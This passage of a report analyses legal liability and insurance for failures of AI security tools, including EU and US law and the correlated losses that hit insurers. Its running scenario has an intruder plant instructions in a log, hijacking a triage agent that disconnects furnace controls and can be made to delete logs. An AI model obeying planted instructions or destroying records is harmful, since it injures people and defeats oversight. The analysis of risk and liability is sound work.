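Suppose the detector's weakness gives each of the vendor's 1,000 customers an extra 0.1% chance a year of an attack that does $2 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $2 million a year, so refusing to spend $300,000 on a fix would be careless. If the only known fix blocked so many harmless files that it cost customers $5 million a year, leaving the weakness might be reasonable, though the vendor might still be careless if it didn't warn customers. The deployer has less excuse for leaving the agent's server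 permission in place. If the permission creates a 1% chance a year of a $2 million injury, the expected harm is $20,000 a year, while removing it might cost $4,000 a year in staff time.

Both the vendor and the deployer could argue that the attacker's crime, rather than their own carelessness, was the legal cause of the injury. Courts tend to reject this argument when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A malware detector exists to stop attacks, so its vendor would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, especially if it already knew the method. A deployer would also struggle to call prompt injection unforeseeable in 2026, when it tops OWASP's ranking of threats.

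The technician must also show that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness. This is fairly simple to show against the deployer, because an agent without the permission could not have disconnected the server. The vendor can argue that the ransomware would have got through anyway. Suppose the detector misses 15% of attacks with the weakness and would miss 5% without it. If the repaired detector would catch everything the unrepaired one catches, the weakness causes ten of every 15 misses, or 67%, which exceeds the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the weakness raised the miss rate only from 5% to 8%, the figure would be 38%, and the technician would need evidence about this particular attack. A copy of the malware showing that the attacker used the known method could be enough.

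Negligence law clearly covers burns, but the economic loss rule usually leaves purely financial losses, such as the factory's lost revenue, to the contract. The Pennsylvania court let the employees claim financial losses because the hospital group's duty did not come from a contract, but courts in other states are often stricter.

Even a successful claimant may not recover the full amount from the vendor, because some US states let a jury assign part of the fault to the attacker. If the claimant's losses are $1 million and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the attacker, the vendor might owe $300,000 in one state and the full $1 million in another.

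### Defective products and agents treated as employees

Product liability applies to commercial sellers. According to Weil and colleagues, a seller is strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, for injuries from foreseeable uses of a product with a defective design, manufacture or accompanying information. In practice, many US courts find a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, which brings the test close to negligence. If a vendor had a working fix and did not release it, the claimant can cite that fix as the alternative. A vendor with no fix could still be liable for failing to warn.

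A claimant may first have to persuade the court that the detector is a product. US courts have often treated software as a service or as information, and a detector looks more like a service if the vendor hosts it than if the customer installs it.

Product liability is unlikely to apply to the deployer, because it did not sell the agent. But employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. If an employee had disconnected the server after reading a forged order, the employer would be liable only if the employee had been careless. An analyst who obeyed an order found in the username field of a log would seem careless. By that standard, a deployer could be liable for a hijacked agent even if it had given the agent reasonable permissions.

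### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. Lawmakers corrected this date in May from "after 9 December".

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, which settles in the EU a question that troubles US courts. Its recitals, or explanatory passages, include cloud services and AI systems in that definition. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. If a defective language model makes the agent defective, the injured person can claim the whole loss from either the vendor or the model provider. When the manufacturer is outside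 the EU, its European importer is also liable.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements, and the recitals confirm that a security vulnerability can make a product defective. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, but the wording also fits a malware detector. One missed attack would not prove a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a detector to catch everything. However, a vendor cannot make a defective product safe by warning that it may miss threats.

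The attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals mention a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, so a court could not assign 70% of the technician's losses to the attacker the way some US juries can. A court may reduce the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was also at fault, for example by failing to install an update.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. That defence fails if the defect is in software they still control, or comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not oblige vendors to issue updates, but a vendor that stops issuing them can still be sued. Vendors are not liable for a failure to install an update when installation is beyond their control, so if the factory ignored a fix the vendor supplied,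 the technician might have to sue the factory under national negligence law instead.

A vendor can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the vendor controlled the product. This defense might cover an entirely new evasion method, but it would not cover one described in a published paper, even if nobody at the vendor had read it.

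Claimants also face a lighter burden of proof. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity. The vendor can rebut these presumptions, but claimants no longer lose simply because they cannot explain why its model accepted a malicious file.

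### Why most deployers cannot use the directive

Under the directive, neither a contract nor a national law can cap liability to an injured person. But only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Loss after an attack | Can the victim claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company wires $800,000 after an email evades its filter | No | Companies cannot claim |
| Ransomware stops the factory | No | Companies cannot claim |
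| A thief empties a consumer's bank account after a phishing filter fails | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A hijacked agent leaks a patient's medical file | No | Privacy violations fall under other laws |
| Antivirus software misses ransomware that destroys a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, if the software was defective | The data are private |
| A hijacked agent causes the technician's burns | Yes, if the agent was defective | It is a personal injury |

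ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. These companies will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for financial losses. Most losses from attacks on AI security systems are companies' financial losses, so the directive changes little for a typical deployer. It can add to a deployer's risks, because a company that develops an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

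Companies can still sue under their contracts or national negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including for companies, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over the idea in October.

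Products already on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules. The law firm Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way its maker did not foresee in the first risk assessment, and also increases or changes the danger. An update that let a triage agent disconnect servers for the first time might qualify, though weekly retraining of a detector probably would not.

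### National laws before the deadline

EU countries have to write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably miss the date. According to Reed Smith's law firm summary, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress.

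Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the law was due to apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

A delay in passing the national law matters because people generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A victim harmed by the delay may be able to claim compensation from the state, but this is slower and less certain than suing the vendor.

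The finished laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. If an entirely new method defeats a vendor's detector, the vendor could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make the presumptions about defects and causation easier to trigger.

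### The AI Act's robustness duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to make them resilient to attackers who try to change the systems' outputs or behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoning and evasion. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the management of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

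Most AI security systems will probably not have to meet them even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity and systems that detect financial fraud. Under its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity also don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. An agent that both investigates alerts and operates a power station's equipment might lose the cybersecurity exception.

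The exceptions also affect liability, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. A claimant cannot use the AI Act's robustness duties to establish this presumption for a detector that does not have to meet them. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, may be more useful because it requires manufacturers to deal with known vulnerabilities. Its main duties start in December 2027.

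### The SAFETY Act and proposals in Congress

The SAFETY Act of 2002, a US law, limits the liability of some security vendors. It lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism technology, which may include cybersecurity products. If an approved product fails in an act of terrorism, the vendor owes no more than the insurance the department requires it to carry. Victims cannot get punitive damages, and they can sue only the vendor, not the customers who used the product. If the department required $10 million of insurance and the victims lost $60 million, they would recover at most $10 million.

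A higher level of approval, called certification, also gives the vendor a defence that normally defeats the claim altogether, unless the vendor deceived the department when it applied. In 2015, the security company FireEye announced that the department had certified its malware detection technology.

This protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the attack was an act of terrorism, and no Secretary appears to have done so for a cyberattack. Ordinary ransomware attacks would probably not qualify, because the attackers want money. A vendor can also lose the protection by changing its product in a way that could significantly reduce the product's effectiveness. This is a particular risk for a vendor that keeps retraining its detector.

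Recent proposals in Congress would increase developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would remove some obstacles for outsiders who sue an AI developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) from the news site Transformer.

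After a prompt injection, liability would depend heavily on the meaning of "unintended". Neither the developer nor the deployer intended the agent to disconnect the furnace controls, but the attacker did. If the final wording defined "unintended" only by what the developer and user intended, the developer of the language model could be liable to the technician even though the deployer had chosen the agent's permissions. Developers would then have reason to restrict what security vendors may build on their models.

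### The dispute over strict liability

Weil and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms caused by AI, together with compulsory insurance for certain uses. Three of the paper's seven contributors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or for Aioi R&D Lab, and insurers would gain business from such a requirement.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) sets out the mainstream argument for strict liability before criticising it. The argument is that AI decisions are so opaque that victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect, so companies that sell AI should pay for the injuries it causes. This would give the companies a reason to make AI safer, and their liability insurance would compensate the victims. For a security product, the technician would not have to argue about whether a repaired detector would have stopped the attack.

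Geistfeld, who leads work on AI liability at the American Law Institute, objects to strict liability because many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Strict liability would insure the same injuries a second time, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. If the extra cost exceeded the benefit of fewer injuries, the rule would harm the people it was meant to protect.

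The invented firm with the email filter illustrates the objection. Suppose it insures all of its $100,000 in expected losses. With a target loss ratio of 60%, the premium is $167,000, which includes $67,000 for the insurer's costs and profit. Now suppose the vendor becomes strictly liable, buys its own insurance against the same losses, and adds the premium to the filter's price. Strict liability also leads the vendor to improve the filter, which reduces expected losses by 10%.

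| | Without strict liability | With strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Costs and profit of the firm's insurer | $67,000 | $60,000 |
| Costs and profit of the vendor's insurer | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total the firm pays | $167,000 | $210,000 |

The firm suffers fewer losses but pays $43,000 more. It would gain only if strict liability reduced losses by more than about 29%. The calculation assumes the firm keeps its own policy. It leaves out lawyers' fees and the cost of improving the filter, and including them would raise the required reduction.

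The objection is weaker where victims have no insurance of their own. A family is unlikely to have insured its photos, so making the antivirus vendor pay would duplicate little coverage. The objection is also weaker if a company can rely on the vendor's liability in place of most of its own policy. Few companies could, because they need cover for attacks unrelated to the filter, and their own insurer usually pays sooner than a defendant.

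Strict liability could also create moral hazard, because a factory that expected the vendor to pay for every missed attack would have less reason to install updates or restrict an agent's permissions. The EU directive partly avoids this problem, because it excludes companies' own losses and leaves the factory open to negligence claims. A US rule could instead reduce a deployer's compensation when its carelessness contributed to the loss.

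### When the liable company cannot pay

A court judgment is worth only what the defendant can pay. Weil and colleagues describe people who misuse AI as often "judgment-proof", meaning that the courts can reach too little of their money for a lawsuit to deter them. Most criminals who attack security products are also judgment-proof, and a small vendor can be too.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a vendor worth $2 million knows of a weakness with a 1% chance a year of causing $20 million of harm to others. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, so a fix that costs $50,000 a year is worthwhile. But the vendor can lose at most its $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year. Even under strict liability, it saves money by not fixing the weakness, and if an attack causes that harm, the victims recover at most a tenth of their losses.

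Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer knew about the weakness. The insurer would charge at least $200,000 a year to cover the full $20 million, so the vendor would save money by paying for the fix. An insurer that did not know would charge the careless vendor the same as a careful one, so the weakness would remain even though the victims would get paid.

Insurers may not offer enough cover to make such a requirement workable. According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), the largest AI companies could not buy as much insurance as they wanted, and some considered setting aside investors' money for legal claims. EconoFact warns that unless companies have a way to share the risk, lawsuits over AI could bankrupt many of them. If a model provider went bankrupt, security vendors that built their agents on its model could not recover their own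 payments from it.

The EU directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If the vendor cannot pay, the model provider may be liable for the technician's whole loss, but only if the model itself was defective. If nobody liable can pay, EU countries may, but need not, compensate victims from a special fund, preferably one that uses no public money. A fund financed equally by all security vendors would pay more victims, but careful vendors would help pay for the failures of careless ones.

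## When one failure hits many policyholders at once

A compensation fund, like an insurer, pays the victims of one company's failure with money that the other companies contributed. This works only if most contributors have no losses of their own that year. An attack that defeats a widely used AI security system can cause losses at hundreds of contributors at once.

### A portfolio of 1,000 firms

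The policy priced earlier for the invented firm pays $38,000 a year on average, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and at least $1 million after a large loss. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, is about $148,000, nearly four times the average.

Suppose the insurer sells this policy to 1,000 such firms whose losses are independent. It then pays $38 million a year on average. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of policies:

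√1,000 × $148,000 ≈ $4.7 million.

In about 19 years out of 20, the insurer pays between $29 million and $47 million. It collects $63 million in premiums, so claims alone will almost never exceed its income.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same email filter, and in one year out of 20 criminals find a bypass that causes 200 extra losses. At an average of $190,000 each, these losses add $38 million to the insurer's payments, doubling them to $76 million, which is $13 million more than its premiums. If losses were independent, a year this bad would be about eight standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen. Yet the risk of a bypass raises the insurer's average yearly payments by only $1.9 million, or $1,900 per policy. The insurer may not see the problem in its own records, because it has a 60% chance of going ten years without such a bypass.

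Selling more policies does little to reduce this risk. The table shows the standard deviation of yearly payments as a share of their average, assuming that a bypass always causes one extra loss for every five customers.

| Policies | Independent losses | With the shared bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 21% |

The insurer also needs to have $38 million available every year in case the bypass happens. If investors want an 8% annual return for putting that money at risk, that costs the insurer $3 million a year, more than the expected loss from the bypass. Together, the expected loss and the return to investors add about $4,900 to each $63,000 premium.

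Leung and colleagues argue that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst correlated loss from a shared AI model. In this example they might, because the premium would rise by only 8%. But the insurer would need $1 billion if one failure cost it the full $1 million limit on all 1,000 policies. At 8% a year, keeping that sum available would cost $80 million annually, more than all the premiums combined. The argument therefore depends on how many customers a single failure can affect and how large their losses are.

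### What links the losses

Customers of the same security vendor share a weakness, and customers of different vendors may too if their agents run on the same language model or cloud service. Some attacks also transfer between models. Gray Swan's fixed set of injections worked on many models, though seldom on Fable 5.1, so using different models can reduce the correlation between losses without eliminating it.

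According to Hinton, RAND's report on insuring AI lists five ways AI losses could accumulate. They include universal attacks, which exploit the same vulnerability in many AI systems, and dependence on a common model or cloud provider. AI can also amplify ordinary cyberattacks. In early 2026, for example, a criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in at least 55 countries by finding weak passwords rather than a flaw in the product.

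Another of RAND's mechanisms is legal shock, in which a court ruling or enforcement action makes many companies liable at once for a widespread practice. A court might rule that it is negligent to let an agent that reads untrusted text control production servers. Victims of earlier attacks could then sue many deployers, whichever vendors those deployers used, so an insurer can't protect itself by choosing customers that use different AI products.

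*AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026), from the modelling firm CyberCube, sorts AI losses into six "event families". The right column of the table applies these families to security products.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design creates legal exposure | A vendor trains a filter on private emails without permission |
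| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from the AI | An analyst believes a false report that an intrusion is harmless |
| Automated decision failure | The AI makes a bad decision itself | An agent closes a genuine alert |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision has physical consequences | An agent disconnects a furnace's controls |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers exploit people or machines through AI | An intruder plants instructions in a log |
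| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the underlying AI technology fails or becomes unavailable | A compromised model affects several vendors' agents |

One prompt injection could fall into three of these families, because planted text can cause a bad decision that injures someone. An insurer that modelled each family separately would have to avoid counting that loss three times.

The last family includes failures that involve no attacker. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 three days after release, and the model returned on 1 July. A security agent that depended on it would have needed a replacement immediately.

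Laux and colleagues give no frequencies or losses for the six families, so an insurer can use the framework to look for exposure but not to price it. They also explain that measurement is hard because a scan from outside can show that a company uses a certain model, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. A model built into another firm's security product is probably even harder to find. CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it gains if they decide that AI risk needs modelling.

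### Evidence from the CrowdStrike outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update that led to Delta's lawsuit was an accident rather than an attack, but it is the best evidence of what a failure in a shared security product can cost. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customer organisations, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

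Analysts published estimates within weeks, but they measured different losses. Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion. CyberCube and Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses worldwide, while Guidewire, an insurance software company, estimated economic losses.

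| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies | $5.4 billion |
| Parametrix | The insured part of those losses | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion |
| Guidewire | Economic losses | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured losses worldwide | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses worldwide | $0.3 billion to $1 billion |

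Analysts agree fairly well on the insured losses but not on the total losses. Parametrix's figure for the Fortune 500 alone is nearly twice the top of Guidewire's range. Since analysts disagree this much about an event that has already happened, their estimates for a future attack will be even less certain.

Insurers could easily afford the outage. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) puts worldwide cyber premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2024, so even CyberCube's highest estimate was about 10% of a year's premiums. Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reports that people in the industry described the financial effect as negligible a year after the outage.

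One reason was the waiting period in most cyber policies, which typically excludes the first 4 to 12 hours of an interruption. CrowdStrike released a fix quickly, and many customers recovered before their cover began. Guy Carpenter adds that less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance were affected, and that an accident involves no ransom and little spending on forensic investigation or data recovery.

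An attack through a security product would probably cost more per victim, because it would bring those expenses and could last well beyond the waiting period. But it might reach fewer victims, because a bypass harms only the customers that someone attacks, while a faulty update breaks every computer that installs it. Suppose criminals used a bypass to plant ransomware at 1% of CrowdStrike's customers, and each had the same policy as the factory in the first section. Their insurers would pay 240 × $5 million = $1.2 billion, which is within CyberCube's range for the whole outage. Automated attacks could reach more than 1% of customers.

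Security products also tend to have the access needed to do widespread damage. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, points out that most vendors can't interfere with a customer's operating system as CrowdStrike's update did. Its *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities* lists AI in security roles among four ways AI could add to accumulation, because such systems need high-level privileges and make critical decisions. Guy Carpenter earns money when insurers buy protection against events like these.

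### How bad an attack could be

Published estimates for larger events concern cyberattacks in general. Guy Carpenter estimated in 2024 that ransomware affecting a widely used operating system could cause insurable losses of $600 million to $2 billion. CyberCube's model includes scenarios expected once in 200 years, with losses of up to 234% of premiums. Applied to the whole $15 billion market, that would be $35 billion, more than 17 times Guy Carpenter's upper estimate. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Guy Carpenter did not say how likely its scenario was. But an insurer that chose the wrong one as its worst case could hold far too little or far too much money.

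Smaller events may be a more immediate problem. Guy Carpenter counts five medium-sized events, which it calls "Kitty Cats", between May 2023 and July 2024, and estimates that together they could cost more than 10% of a year's premiums. It also finds that commercial models disagree more about events of this size than about the most extreme ones. S&P Global (2025) describes a similar case, a ransomware attack on the airport software MUSE that disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. Such an attack can lead to many small and medium claims at dozens of insurers. A bypass of one vendor's detector would probably resemble these events more than a $35 billion catastrophe.

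### Caps and reinsurance

An insurer can reduce accumulation by limiting how many of its customers use the same product. Suppose the 1,000 firms are divided equally among four filters, each with its own 1-in-20 chance of a bypass. The chance of at least one bypass in a year rises from 5% to 19%, but each bypass costs $9.5 million instead of $38 million. The average yearly cost stays at $1.9 million. The benefit disappears if all four vendors use the same model and one attack works against all of them, so the insurer has to ask which model each product uses.

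The insurer could also cap its total payment for any one shared failure. With a cap of $10 million, the 200 victims of the bypass would receive an average of $50,000 each instead of $190,000. A deployer can't tell from its policy limit how much it would receive under such a cap, because that depends on how many other customers suffer the same attack. Leung and colleagues expect such limits, and exclusions for failures at a model provider, to appear well before any government programme.

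Reinsurance lets the insurer keep its promises to customers while passing some of the claims to a reinsurer. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of the year's claims above $50 million, up to a limit of $40 million. In the year of the bypass, it would pay $26 million of the $76 million in claims. The insurer would pay the other $50 million, which is less than its premiums, but the difference would not cover all its expenses.

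The reinsurer faces the same problem on a larger scale. If it sold this contract to ten insurers whose customers all used the same filter, it would owe $260 million in one year. It can balance that risk against hurricanes and earthquakes, which don't depend on email filters, but to balance it against its other cyber contracts, it must know which products those customers use. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) reports another reinsurance broker's warning that this kind of accumulation is hard to model with existing approaches.

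### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass extreme losses to investors through a catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a company set up for the bond, which pays them interest. If a disaster defined in the bond's terms occurs, the insurer receives some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

In December 2025, the insurer Beazley raised $300 million in this way to cover cyber events until the end of 2028. The table gives the terms from Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025). Each of the bond's three parts covers a share of Beazley's losses from a single event, within a certain range. The chances shown are initial estimates from a commercial risk model.

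| Beazley's loss from one event | Investors' money | Yearly chance of a payment | Expected yearly loss | Yearly interest for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million to $600 million | $60 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% |
| $600 million to $1 billion | $100 million | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% |
| $1 billion to $1.4 billion | $140 million | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% |

Beazley pays investors about $25 million a year to take on the risk, while the model predicts that Beazley will recover an average of only $3.7 million a year. Investors may demand nearly seven times the expected loss because they distrust the model or because they want a high return for money they could lose all at once, and the price alone doesn't show which.

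The bond would not help with many smaller events, because it counts each event separately. If three attacks in one year each cost Beazley $400 million, the company would lose $1.2 billion and recover nothing from the bond. If criminals reused one bypass for months, Beazley might have to show that hundreds of separate thefts, perhaps by different gangs, were one event.

Losses from the CrowdStrike outage and a more recent Microsoft outage were far below these amounts. Euler ILS, an investment manager in this market, estimated the whole industry's losses from the Microsoft outage at $100 million to $1 billion, according to *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026).

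Leung and colleagues think catastrophe bonds for shared AI models have not appeared because nobody has agreed on what should trigger a payout. For example, a bond that paid whenever a model went offline for a day might pay when no insurer had lost money, or fail to pay after a costly prompt injection. Beazley's bond avoids this problem by paying according to Beazley's actual losses. It could therefore cover losses from a bypassed AI detector if the underlying policies covered them and the bond's terms did not exclude them. Investors would still need an estimate of how likely such a bypass is.

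The market remains small. No new cyber bonds of this type had appeared in 2026 by early September (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). In November, Beazley began seeking at least $200 million through its fifth PoleStar Re bond (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The rating agency S&P attributes the market's limited size to an ample supply of ordinary reinsurance (Willard, 2026, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*).

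### War exclusions after NotPetya

Some attacks are so large that insurers would rather exclude them from coverage than find someone to share the cost. In June 2017, attackers hijacked the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, destructive malware that looked like ransomware. It reached companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, according to a US government estimate. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

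The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a civilian company's accounting software, and the remaining parties settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich in 2022.

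Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its insurers in August 2022 to write clearer exclusions into their standalone cyber policies. From the end of March 2023, new and renewed policies had to exclude losses from war. They also had to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise.

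Under this second condition, the exclusion applies to a state-backed attack only if the attack also seriously harms a state. If government hackers evaded a mail filter and stole money from 200 companies, the exclusion should not apply, because the thefts would probably not impair any state's ability to function. The exclusion would probably apply if the hackers used a poisoned detector to shut down a country's power grid and banks. It therefore protects insurers from the most extreme events but not from the 200 extra losses in the portfolio example. Some insurers use broader wording, so a deployer needs to check whether the exclusion in its own policy requires harm to a state.

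### When nobody can prove who attacked

An insurer normally has to prove that a state-attack exclusion applies. This can be difficult because the best evidence may be secret, a government may have diplomatic reasons not to accuse another, and some attackers leave false clues. The Lloyd's Market Association has published model clauses that let the insurer and policyholder rely on any objectively reasonable evidence, which may include a government's official statement. They can therefore settle a claim when governments stay silent, but they may still disagree about what the evidence shows.

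Attribution can also take longer than a victim can wait. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. A factory that needs $5 million to restart production could run out of cash long before that. It could ask for a policy that requires the insurer to pay while attribution is unresolved, but the insurer might then be unable to recover the money.

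Attacks on AI security systems make it even harder to tell who caused a loss. A detector that lets malware through may keep no record of why it accepted the file, and an attacker who hijacks an agent may get it to delete the logs. Criminals may also copy a bypass that a state used first. If government hackers caused 30 of the 200 losses and criminals caused the other 170, the same evasion method would appear in every case, so insurers could not use it to tell which victims' losses were excluded.

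If a single group caused all 200 losses, the finding about who was behind it would affect every claim, so the insurer might owe all $38 million or nothing. If a court decided that the exclusion in the insurer's policies did not apply, but a broader one in its reinsurance contract did, the insurer would have to pay its customers without recovering the $26 million it expected from the reinsurer.

### Mutual insurers and government backstops

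Companies that can't buy enough cover could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The mutual would enforce standards, pay for joint safety research and have members review each other's incidents. Dattani co-founded the AI insurer AIUC.

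A mutual insurer could give security vendors a reason to warn each other about new attacks, since each would pay part of the others' losses. It would do less to spread the cost of a shared failure. Suppose ten vendors contribute $20 million each. The $200 million could pay for four separate failures costing $50 million each. If a flaw in a language model they all used cost each vendor $50 million, the mutual would owe $500 million and could pay only 40% of it. It would need reinsurance from companies that don't depend on the same model.

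Governments can cover losses too large for private insurers. The US terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002 and extended in 2019 to the end of 2027, is a common model. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the Treasury certifies the event as terrorism and the industry's losses exceed $200 million. If similar terms applied to AI failures, the insurer with $63 million in premiums would bear the first $12.6 million of the $38 million loss from the bypass. The government would pay about $20 million of the rest, and the insurer about $5 million.

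The existing programme is unlikely to help after most attacks on AI security systems, because criminals who want money are not usually trying to coerce a population or influence a government. A new programme would need its own definition of a covered event. Covering only state attacks would raise the same attribution problem as the war exclusions, while covering any failure of a shared AI model could leave taxpayers paying for a vendor's poor testing. Leung and colleagues consider a government backstop the option with the greatest moral hazard. They also expect it to develop last, because no AI failure has yet forced governments to act. The ample supply of cyber reinsurance that S&P describes also weakens the case for acting now, although reinsurers could withdraw after a major attack.

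Other current US proposals would involve government without making it pay. CSIS points to fire insurers, who founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. State and local governments usually adopt its model safety codes, partly because insurers charge more where enforcement is weak. A similar code for AI security could require vendors to warn every customer quickly about a known bypass, which would reduce the number of victims. But if the code led every vendor to adopt the same defence, an attacker who defeated it could reach every vendor's customers.

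Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government make insurers estimate the cost of severe AI scenarios, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. One scenario could be a month-long bypass of a widely used detector. Each insurer would report how much it would pay, and the government could add up the estimates to find concentrations of risk that no single insurer can see. To make these estimates, insurers would have to know which of their customers use that detector and which other products run on the same model.
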